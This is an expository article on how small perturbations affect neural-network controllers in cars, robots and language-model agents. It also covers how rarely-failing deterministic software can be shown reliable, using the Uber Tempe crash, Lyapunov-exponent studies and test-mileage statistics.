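Training on altered images made the Passat's network more robust to rain, glare and sensor faults. Another remedy is to let the network adjust itself while it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that, across six models in severe simulated fog, this recovered 57.6 per cent of the lost path accuracy but reversed only 23.3 per cent of the increase in collisions. In snow, the figures were 26.0 and 19.9 per cent. A controller that keeps learning in operation is also harder to certify.

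### Blur and camera position in robot policies

Robot researchers have larger samples because a simulated arm can try the same task thousands of times. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven robot policies on 40 simulated tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, for a total of 93,800 attempts. The policies succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of attempts without disturbances and 40 to 63 per cent with them. The lower figures are averages that also include garbled instructions and delayed commands, so the drop can't be attributed to visual changes alone.

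The type of change mattered more than how striking it looked to a person. The policy π0.5 kept 77 per cent of its normal success rate when the brightness changed, but only 34 per cent when the image was out of focus. Covering part of the view reduced success the most, to a third of the normal rate on average across the seven policies.

Results under slight motion blur did not show which policies would fail under strong blur. With slight blur, π0.5 kept 67 per cent of its normal success rate and another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 per cent. With strong blur, TBD-VLA still kept about 68 per cent, while π0.5 fell to 0.5 per cent.

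Moving the camera is especially harmful. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that policies were most vulnerable to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position, and less affected by changes in lighting and background. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) summarises the effect of viewpoint in those tests as a drop in success from over 90 per cent to below 30. Newer policies seem to do better. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six of them averaged 58 per cent success with a moved camera and were largely unaffected by changes in lighting. Moving the camera probably does more harm than changing the lighting because it changes which place on the table each place in the image corresponds to. In dimmer light, a cup is still at the same place in the image, so the same movement will reach it.

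The problem also occurs on real robots, but not in every task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot trained with several camera positions hung headphones on a stand in only 5 of 30 attempts with the camera in a new position. After extra training to make its actions agree across views, it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts at this task and closed a laptop lid in all 30. The lid is large and its hinge guides the movement, so an error of a centimetre matters less.

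### Changes as small as a rounding error

The smallest changes tested so far are close to the limits of computer arithmetic. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They changed the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model by a tiny amount, then measured the change in the last internal result the model computes before scoring words. Dividing the size of the second change by the size of the first gives a ratio like the slope in the braking example.

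They distinguish three regimes:

- *Constant*: the nudge is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
- *Chaotic*: the nudge survives, but rounding errors determine what happens to it. With nudges of 10⁻¹⁰, the output moved by similar amounts whatever the direction of the nudge, although the network's true slopes in those directions differ enormously.
- *Signal-dominated*: with nudges of about 0.1, the true slopes show again, and a nudge in a steep direction has more effect than one in a flat direction.

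All three regimes appear in every number format tested, but the shorter the format, the larger the input change needed to move from one regime to the next.

Islam and colleagues then increased the nudge in minute steps and calculated the ratio for each step. The median was exactly 0 for both models and both sets of prompts, so most steps changed nothing. The means ranged from 260,000 to 8.8 million. (The GPT-OSS figures come from only ten prompts per set, the Llama figures from a hundred.)

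These means are large because they come from dividing rare small jumps by extremely small steps, not because the system is chaotic. A digital thermometer may flicker from 20 to 21 degrees while the room warms by a millionth of a degree. The ratio at that step is a million, but the reading is never off by more than about a degree. In the language models, the output never drifted more than 0.015 from where it started, and in three of the four settings it drifted less than 0.0004, whereas in a chaotic system the drift would have kept growing.

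The margins between the best and second-best word support the same conclusion. They averaged 0.54 to 0.98 and hardly changed during the nudging. The smallest margin reported for any setting is 0.50, so the model would have picked the same word throughout.

Another of their experiments comes close to settling whether this sensitivity is chaotic. In one direction, the true slope is 615, but a single measurement with a tiny nudge gave more than 900. When they added slightly different noise to the input and averaged 100 runs, the estimate settled near 600. Chaos would not average out like this, so beneath the rounding errors there is an ordinary function with a steep but finite slope.

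Tiny changes can have erratic effects when two outputs are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the internal numbers for the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two leading words had almost equal scores. They then varied those numbers in two directions, on a grid 201 points wide with steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which word won at each point. The winner differed in 15.4 to 16.3 per cent of pairs of neighbouring points, and the grid contained about 800 separate regions. With a single straight boundary, at most about 0.5 per cent of pairs would differ, and with winners chosen by coin toss, 50 per cent would. At this scale the boundary is speckled, and a point's neighbours do not reliably predict its winner.

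But the whole map is only 0.00000002 wide, and the researchers had to construct the tie. The smallest step of an ordinary camera, one brightness level out of 256, is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 40 million times the step on the grid. A controller would rarely come that close to a tie. Islam and colleagues also blame rounding for failure rates of 23 to 31 per cent in systems of several cooperating language models, but they did not test any such system.

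### The Uber crash in Tempe

A changed decision does the most harm when the rest of the software handles it badly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

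| Seconds before impact | The software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
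| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time her label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It couldn't calculate a speed from one position, so it treated her as stationary again. If the label then stayed at vehicle or bicycle and she was in a lane, the software predicted that she would travel along it. She was walking across the road the whole time, and a program that kept her positions when the label changed could have detected that.

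When Uber's software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than it was allowed to use. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and to rely on the operator in the driver's seat to handle the emergency. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

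The labels may have changed because the margin between their scores was tiny, since a person pushing a bicycle resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist. This can't be confirmed from the timeline, which contains only the labels and not the scores. The loss of her history has a clearer cause, which is a rule about what to do when a label changes.

Investigators could explain the crash almost step by step from the recorded data. Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber's engineers already knew about the crash when they wrote that version, which weakens the result as evidence.

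Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Its operators had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of the road, and their training covered it, so the NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the danger. An engineer could also have worked out from the software's rules alone that it would lose track of anything whose label kept changing. But nobody could have worked out from those rules which people, in which light, would make the label change. That would have required running the perception software on a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

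## How small differences grow when a network controls a machine

In a closed loop, a controller can reduce or increase a small difference at every step. Whether the difference shrinks or grows depends on the machine as well as the network.

### How feedback shrinks or enlarges a difference

Suppose two cars with the braking controller are both 10 metres from an obstacle, one approaching it at 6 metres per second and the other at 5.4. The faster car brakes at once and the slower car one step later. Without braking, they would be 60 centimetres apart after one second. With the controller, they are never more than 8 centimetres apart during that second, and by the end their speeds differ by 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.6. The controller brakes whenever a car is going too fast for its distance from the obstacle, so it slows the faster car more.

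Correcting too strongly has the opposite effect. Suppose a lane-keeping controller measures how far a car is from the centre of its lane and, at each step, moves it back by k times that distance. Then

next error = (1 − k) × error

With k = 0.5, an error of 10 centimetres shrinks to 5, then to 2.5, and soon becomes negligible. With k = 2.2, the car overshoots to 12 centimetres on the other side, then to 14.4 centimetres back on the first side, and is 62 centimetres from the centre after ten steps. The gap between two cars with slightly different errors shrinks or grows by the same factor as the errors themselves.

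Most machines have many state variables, but the calculation for small differences has the same form:

next difference = (A + B·K) × difference

A describes how a difference in the machine's state carries over to the next step if the action stays the same, B describes how strongly an action moves the machine, and K is the controller's Jacobian (its list of slopes). In the lane example, A = 1, B = 1 and K = −k. If something alters a single action, B determines how far the machine moves from its original path, and A + B·K multiplies that difference at every later step. The slopes usually change as the machine moves, and the Lyapunov exponent gives the difference's average growth rate along the path.

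### Measuring chaos in simulated robots

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for seven simulated tasks. The three simple tasks were moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up. In the other four, a two-legged "walker" had to stand, walk or run, and a "cheetah" had to run. Young and Pugeault trained controllers with three reinforcement-learning methods (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3), using three random seeds for each combination of task and method. The simulator was deterministic, so a difference in the starting state was enough to explain any later difference.

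For each controller, they took 20 starting states and shifted each by 10⁻⁴ along every state variable in turn. They tracked how fast the shifted runs separated over 1,000 steps, scaling the separations back down every ten steps to keep them small.

SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simple tasks, so small differences died out. Dreamer V3 had slightly positive exponents on those tasks. On the four walker and cheetah tasks, all three methods had positive exponents.

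Young and Pugeault call a loop chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and the sum of all its exponents is negative. A negative sum means a small cloud of states shrinks in volume, but the states may still not stay bounded. For example, if x grows by 10 per cent at each step while y halves, the sum is negative but x grows forever. The label is still reasonable for these robots because their joint angles and speeds have practical limits.

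Lyapunov regularisation is meant to reduce this chaos in Dreamer V3, a controller that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what will happen next. The method has Dreamer V3 predict three futures from the same state and penalises the controller when they spread apart. The table compares Dreamer V3 without and with this penalty. The number of steps is how long a difference takes to grow from 10⁻⁴ to 1, calculated with the prediction-horizon formula.

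| Task | Largest exponent | Steps to grow from 10⁻⁴ to 1 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 283 → never | 870 → 881 |
| Balance pole | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 370 → 399 | 979 → 971 |
| Swing pole up | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 618 → 392 | 781 → 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 55 → 141 | 973 → 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 57 → 66 | 949 → 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 68 → 83 | 646 → 698 |
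| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 273 → 325 | 738 → 675 |

The exponents are per step, and one of their examples is consistent with horizons of this length. When they changed the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees, the runs were clearly different after about 50 steps. A difference of 1 is large, since for a joint angle it means one radian, or 57 degrees. For the walking task without the penalty, a measurement ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by only 14 steps.

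The penalty more than doubled the horizon for standing but added only nine steps for walking, and it made swinging the pole up less predictable. The smaller changes could be due to chance, because each figure is an average over only three training runs.

A lower exponent also did not reliably make the controllers more robust to noise. When Young and Pugeault added random noise to every observation, the penalty improved rewards in four of the six tasks. These included swinging the pole up, where the exponent had risen, but not standing, where it had fallen the most. The exponent describes how one tiny difference grows, whereas constant noise can be large enough to change the controller's behaviour directly.

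### Whether neural networks are to blame

As a baseline, Young and Pugeault used a controller that takes no action, and its exponent was zero in every task. They concluded, correctly, that the networks directly influence the stability of the system, but the baseline doesn't attempt the task. A walker that takes no action can only fall over, and two that start in nearly the same position will probably land about as far apart as they started. A hand-written controller that makes the same robot walk would be a fairer comparison, but they did not test one. Their experiments therefore can't show that neural networks are more chaotic than other controllers that can do the task.

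A hand-written controller can certainly be chaotic. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, give an example with a single adjustable constant, θ:

next state = (1 − s)·a

a = θ·s

The first line is the machine and the second is the controller. With θ = 4, the loop is exactly the chaotic rule x → 4x(1 − x), which has a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2. With θ = 2.5, the state settles at 0.6 and small differences halve at each step. The controller contains no neural network and needs no training, and its one constant, θ, determines whether the loop is chaotic.

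Young and Pugeault's later work suggests that the reward used in training is an important cause. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, point out that the reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. Training then has no direct reason to correct small differences in the rest of the body. GIFT takes a trained controller, runs it from 128 starting states and keeps the run with the highest reward as a reference. It then trains the controller further with a new reward for staying close to that run:

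reward = 1 / ((κ · distance)² + 1)

The distance is measured from the robot's next observation to the corresponding point on the reference run. With the chosen value of κ, the reward is 1 at a distance of 0 and 0.15 at a distance of 1.

For the walking humanoid trained with SAC, GIFT reduced the exponent from 0.1918 to 0.0034 and slightly raised the original reward, from 920 to 940. A difference of 10⁻⁴ would then take about 2,700 steps to grow to 1, instead of 48. Across the six SAC tasks, the exponent fell by a factor of 8 to 56. Walking controlled by a neural network therefore does not have to be chaotic.

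The improvement was much smaller with PPO, another training method. The exponent fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 3.2 in five tasks and rose in the sixth, although Young and Pugeault claim a roughly tenfold reduction for both methods. They warn that GIFT may not work well if the robot starts far from the states covered by its reference run.

A hand-written controller that follows one fixed gait would presumably be stable for the same reason as the GIFT controllers, but one that regulates only height and speed might not be.

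### Unpredictable movements and successful tasks

The standing walker had the largest exponent in the table but earned 973 out of a possible 1,000. After about 55 steps, a forecaster could no longer predict where its joints would be, but could still say it would almost certainly be standing. When Dreamer V3 balanced the pole, the cart and pole kept moving irregularly within a range of positions that all earned high rewards.

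Young and Pugeault also calculated a Lyapunov exponent for the reward itself. It was negative on the three simple tasks, even for Dreamer V3, whose movements were mildly chaotic. It was positive on the walker and cheetah tasks, so small differences in the starting state also led to different rewards. They gave a SAC-trained walker single nudges of various sizes in one direction. It performed well on average, but some tiny nudges sharply reduced its total reward. A successful run from one starting state is therefore weak evidence that the controller will succeed from nearby states.

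Chaotic movement can also end in a fall. In one example from Young and Pugeault's later experiments, the ordinary SAC humanoid fell over, while the GIFT version started in the same position and stayed upright.

However, a low exponent does not guarantee success. The humanoids trained with PPO had exponents of only about 0.01, but they earned rewards of 84 out of 1,000 for standing, 28 for walking and 12 for running. GIFT reduced their exponents further, but it also reduced their rewards to 13, 4 and 8. A robot that always fails in the same way is predictable, so engineers need to measure performance separately from the exponent.

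### When the total reward changes smoothly

Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards. It multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, and adds up the results to get the return. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

Wang and colleagues showed when this discounting is strong enough to compensate for diverging movements. If a starting difference δ grows to about δ·e^(λt) after t steps, the rewards at that step differ by at most a constant times that amount. After discounting, each term of the sum is proportional to

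δ·(γ·e^λ)ᵗ

If γ·e^λ is less than 1, the terms shrink and their sum is at most a fixed multiple of δ. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

λ < −ln γ

For γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01. Every positive exponent in the Dreamer V3 table is above it, while five of the six exponents for SAC with GIFT are below it.

Below the threshold, a small change in the starting state can change the return only by a proportionately small amount. Above it, that guarantee no longer holds and the return can be fractal, meaning that it remains jagged however closely one looks. Young and Pugeault overstate the result when they write that the return is a fractal above the threshold. If every action earned the same reward, for example, the return would be constant however chaotic the movements were.

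Wang and colleagues also give an example in which a tiny starting error leads to a large penalty. A state s is multiplied by θ at each step and clipped to stay between −1 and 1, and the penalty at each step is the size of s. If s starts at exactly 0, the total penalty is 0. With θ = 1.2 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, starting from 10⁻⁴ gives a total penalty of about 63, and starting from 10⁻⁸ gives about 38. Making the starting error ten thousand times smaller therefore reduces the penalty by only about 40%. Unstable growth alone can cause this sensitivity, since the system isn't chaotic and s moves to a limit and stays there.

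The same can happen when the controller's weights change slightly, which was Wang and colleagues' main concern. Many training methods calculate which small change in the weights would improve the return most, and this calculation fails if the return is too jagged to have a slope. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for its chaotic motion, Wang and colleagues estimated that the change in return was proportional to the change in weights raised to the power 0.43. Making the change in weights a hundred times smaller would therefore make the change in return only about seven times smaller. For an ordinary inverted pendulum, the estimate was consistent with a smooth return.

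A return can be fractal only over infinitely many steps. Over a finite run with smooth physics, it is always smooth, but its slopes may still be far too steep to use. At an exponent of 0.1614, differences grow about ten-thousandfold in 57 steps and a hundred-millionfold in 114.

### Compounding error in imitation

Many robots learn by copying an expert instead of from rewards. In behaviour cloning, engineers record an expert's observations and actions, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. The network's small mistakes take the robot into situations slightly different from those in the recordings. The network has less training data for these situations, so it may make larger mistakes there. Researchers call this compounding error.

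Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that compounding error can grow exponentially even under conditions that seem easy. In their main result, the machine is stable both by itself and with the expert in control, and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. The imitator is also smooth, uses only the present state and has no randomness that depends on the state. Any method that trains such an imitator only on recordings of the expert will, on some tasks, produce one whose error in operation grows in proportion to 1.05ᴴ, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is 131 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

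The proof relies on the recordings not showing how to correct certain deviations. In a simplified example, two machines each halve any deviation at every step without steering. On the first machine, the expert's steering would subtract a further 0.6 times the deviation, leaving −0.1 times the original. The second machine's steering works in reverse, so its expert steers the other way to get the same result. If the recordings contain no deviations, they don't show which correction the imitator needs. If it learns the first expert's correction and then controls the second machine, the deviation is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 at each step and grows.

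Doing nothing would be safe on both machines in this example. The full proof rules this out because the expert's recorded actions are not zero and the imitator has to reproduce them. In a simulation of such a system, taking no action or random actions caused larger errors at first than the learned controllers did, but smaller errors in the long run.

The problem is milder for discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, because an imitator can choose exactly the same action as the expert. If it does so at every step, there is no error to grow. But a predicted steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so the loop nearly always has a small error to magnify.

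This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every imitating robot's error grows by 5 per cent per step. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary behaviour cloning can avoid the problem if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states.

### Action chunks and deliberate disturbances

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies. The first is action chunking, in which the network chooses several actions at once and the robot carries them out before the network receives another observation. This helps if the machine itself damps small differences, because during each chunk the network can't react badly to a deviation and the machine has time to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the error in operation is at most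 a fixed multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the run.

A robot arm can meet this condition if the network only chooses target positions and a conventional controller moves the arm to them, but a machine that topples over without constant correction does not. For unstable machines, the worst-case error grows exponentially with any method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings.

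The second remedy is to disturb some of the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The network then trains on recordings that include the expert's recoveries from small deviations. Zhang and colleagues recommend also keeping some undisturbed runs, because disturbances shift the average path. On a simulated humanoid, this approach reliably helped and could work better than DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels the correct actions for situations the network has reached.

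Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, doubt that chunking works in practice mainly because it reduces compounding error. They argue that human experts act partly on things they remember, such as how long they have already paused, while most robot controllers see only the last one or two images. A controller that chooses a new action at every step may therefore keep switching between plans or repeat the same alignment movement forever. Committing to a chunk of actions gets it past the points where it would otherwise get stuck.

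Researchers tested this on four simulated tasks. With human demonstrations, the robot succeeded most often when it carried out several actions before looking again. With demonstrations from a program that used only information available to the network, it did best when it looked again after every action. In a furniture-assembly task, adding deliberate pauses and repeated movements to the program's demonstrations restored the advantage of carrying out several actions between looks.

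Compounding error still mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the program without those pauses, the best controller carried out four actions at a time. Once there were 200 demonstrations, adding more changed the best chunk length only slightly. Zhang and colleagues found a strong benefit from chunking with 100 demonstrations on another task, which is consistent with this. Zeng and colleagues compared the two explanations directly only on the furniture task, so the balance between them could differ on a less stable machine.

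Their own remedy is to give the network a longer memory. With 1,000 demonstrations, controllers with a memory of 12 to 20 images that carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2 per cent of furniture attempts. The best controller with a two-image memory carried out six actions at a time and reached 90.6 per cent. Increasing the memory from two images to eight also improved success in two tasks on real robots, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, and the best number of actions to carry out at a time fell from eight to two.

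### Divergence in real robots

Many vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, produce each chunk of actions by refining a list of random numbers step by step, so they are stochastic unless the program stores the seed. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which one such model succeeded at a task with some random numbers and failed with others. The first movements may differ only slightly, but each one changes the next camera image.

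Fixing the random numbers would make the model's choices repeatable but could also bias them. *ε̃* (2026) reports that the same random numbers tend to push a robot's movements in a similar direction across different tasks, so a robot that always uses the same numbers might repeatedly reach slightly too far to one side.

Small errors in carrying out actions can matter too. In real-robot tests for *RobustVLA* (2025), minor deviations of the kind caused by motor calibration, communication jitter or delays led to large failures later in the task. The remedy was to train the model with the most harmful disturbances to its actions. *DS-VLA* (2026) points out that a robot that can generate a wide variety of actions can't necessarily recover once it leaves its planned path.

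Such failures do not prove that the loop is chaotic. If a gripper closes a centimetre to one side of a cup, it misses immediately, without any exponential growth. To distinguish chaos from a simple miss, engineers would have to start the robot repeatedly from almost the same state and measure how the separation between runs grows. This is much harder on a real robot than in a simulator, where they can shift a joint by exactly 10⁻⁴ and leave everything else unchanged. Mathematical analysis can't yet settle the question either. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (2025) gives a stability condition for controllers that generate actions from random noise, but only for machines described by linear equations.

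### Long runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by writing commands and reading the results, so it also works in a closed loop. Its commands are discrete, so the model usually picks the same word despite a tiny numerical difference, and the difference disappears. But once the agent issues a different command, it may change a file or a web page and receive different information from then on.

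The risk of such a mistake still grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an irreparable mistake with each command, independently of the others. Its chance of making at least one is about 10 per cent over 100 commands and 63 per cent over 1,000. Reducing the error rate tenfold would allow runs about ten times as long at the same risk, whereas reducing the initial error tenfold for the chaotic walking robot extends the forecast by only 14 steps.

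## Estimating how often a deterministic controller will fail

The braking controller has a fault. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, it starts braking 39 metres from the obstacle, but a car that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. The car hits the obstacle every time, and at higher speeds it hits harder. Suppose, for simplicity, that it always stops in time at lower speeds. The controller is deterministic, but an engineer can still sensibly ask how probable a crash is.

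### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

The probability comes from the situations that the car meets. If one approach in 1,000 in town is at 20 metres per second or more, the controller's failure probability there is 0.001 per approach. On a motorway where half of all approaches are that fast, the same program has a failure probability of 0.5. In general,

failure probability = sum over all situations x of P(x)·F(x)

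Here F(x) is 1 if the controller fails in situation x and 0 if it doesn't, and P(x) is the probability of meeting that situation. The program determines F, while P, the operating distribution, depends on where and when people use the car. For a stochastic controller, F(x) can also lie between 0 and 1, but the formula is the same.

Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this view. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli accept that software is either correct or incorrect, but point out that it receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs from its environment, so its errors occur at unpredictable times. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini describe a program as starting with a finite number of faults, some of which show up much more often than others.

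Engineers call failures of this kind systematic, to distinguish them from the random breakdown of a worn part. A program that fails on a particular combination of input, stored state and timing will fail on it again until somebody removes the fault. In a later paper, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) call the word "systematic" somewhat misleading, because it suggests that one could do without probabilities. Engineers still need them because they don't know which inputs are coming or which untried inputs would cause a failure. If they knew the latter, they would fix the fault.

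### The bound of 3/n

Suppose that testers run n independent trials, drawn from the operating distribution, and see no failures. If the failure probability per trial is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 approaches in town without a crash, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability p of a crash per approach is at most about 0.001. If p were any higher, a test of this length would produce at least one crash more than 95 per cent of the time. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that p is below 0.001, because that chance would also depend on what the testers believed about p before the test. With one crash in n approaches, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

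Littlewood and Strigini prefer a calculation that does include prior beliefs. For an observer who starts out with essentially no opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000.

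### A billion hours and 275 million miles

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and a single aircraft has many critical systems. Demonstrating the rate with the 3/n bound takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years on one test unit or 34 years on 10,000 units. Under the other formula, a billion failure-free hours give only an even chance of lasting another billion.

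Butler and Finelli used a target ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second makes 360,000 decisions in that time, so the probability of failure per decision can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly as testing continues. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

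The best-known calculation for cars is from 2016, by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about their report, they took the fatality rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and found that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate the same rate with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation uses the same 3/n bound, where n is the number of miles.

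| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed without a failure | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 crash per 1,000 approaches | 3,000 approaches | |
| At most 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | About two months |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| At most 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 34 years with 10,000 units |

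The times for the two road figures assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The figure of 77 injuries is the American rate for 2013.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20 per cent improvement in the fatality rate. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and the safer cars about 43.6, with a standard deviation of √43.6, or 6.6, from chance. For 95 per cent confidence, the gap has to be 1.645 standard deviations, or 10.9 deaths, which equals the expected gap. Even then, a fleet that really was 20 per cent safer would pass only about half the time. *Automated Driving System Safety* objects that such calculations assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes.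 The inaccuracy matters little here, with about 44 deaths, but would matter a great deal with three.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries needs only about 70 million miles. We can therefore show that a driverless fleet injures fewer people long before we can show that it kills fewer.

When comparing a driverless fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers, the hard part is finding a suitable human rate. A national average includes motorways, snow and drunk drivers, while the fleet may operate only in a few sunny cities at moderate speeds. Its operator may also log every slight injury, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. These biases work in different directions, and driving more miles does not remove them. Operators often produce the comparisons themselves, so it helps to check which roads and types of crash they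 chose before looking at the percentage.

### How the assumptions break

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials represent real use, that conditions stay the same afterwards and that the trials are independent.

The 3,000 clean approaches in town can't be used to estimate how often the same controller fails on the motorway, where it crashes half the time. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure always applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Gaps in a test can be hard to notice. For example, a fleet tested only during the summer holidays may drive millions of miles without meeting a school bus.

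Deliberately difficult tests are also unrepresentative. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, complain that many of them demand manoeuvres that the car's brakes or engine cannot perform, so cars fail without having done anything wrong. Others are too easy. If a car can pass a green light without changing speed, the test doesn't show whether it would have stopped at a red one. Hard tests are good for finding faults, but the share of them that a car passes is not an estimate of how often it will fail on the road.

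A controller's failure rate can change even if its software doesn't. If a higher speed limit raises the share of fast approaches in town from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the braking controller will crash ten times as often. The failure-rate calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, but a contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system-safety mailing list defended it in December 2025 as a check on the best possible case. If the evidence would be inadequate even under constant conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

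Independence fails most obviously when a tester repeats a test. If a deterministic controller stops safely from 15 metres per second once, it will do so in all 3,000 runs under identical conditions, so those runs count as one trial. Consecutive inputs during a drive are nearly as repetitive. A car that drives along an empty road for six minutes, running its network ten times a second, provides less evidence than 3,600 independent trials would. Butler and Finelli treat each input as a separate trial with the same failure probability, which keeps the mathematics simple. Approaches, trips or miles are better units, although trips by a hundred cars on the same street on the same morning are still not independent, because they share the same weather and roadworks.

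Engineers in other fields need fewer tests because one result covers many cases. A bridge that carries 20 tonnes will also carry 10. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots for a similar property they call rationality, meaning that an autopilot that passes a difficult test also passes easier ones of the same kind. They also tested for determinacy, meaning that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from one state can complete it from every state along the way. Most of the autopilots lacked these properties.

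An autopilot that lacks determinacy in this sense isn't necessarily stochastic, because restarting it halfway through a run may not restore its memory of where the other cars have been. Either way, one successful run doesn't show that similar runs would succeed, so the tester has to count each of them as untested.

### How much earlier evidence is worth

The mailing-list contributor objects to Kalra and Paddock because nobody puts a car on the road knowing only how many miles it has driven. The contributor thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what developers could already claim.

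The formula of Littlewood and Strigini can show this. Suppose the earlier evidence is worth b hours of clean running. The probability of another t hours without failure is then

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

If b is a million and the test lasts 1,000 hours, the time that the program has an even chance of surviving rises from 1,000,000 hours to 1,001,000. The test adds almost nothing, so the claim depends on whether the earlier evidence was really worth a million hours. A good track record isn't worth that much. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and we started with no opinion about it, its probability of succeeding in the eleventh is 11/12, or 92 per cent.

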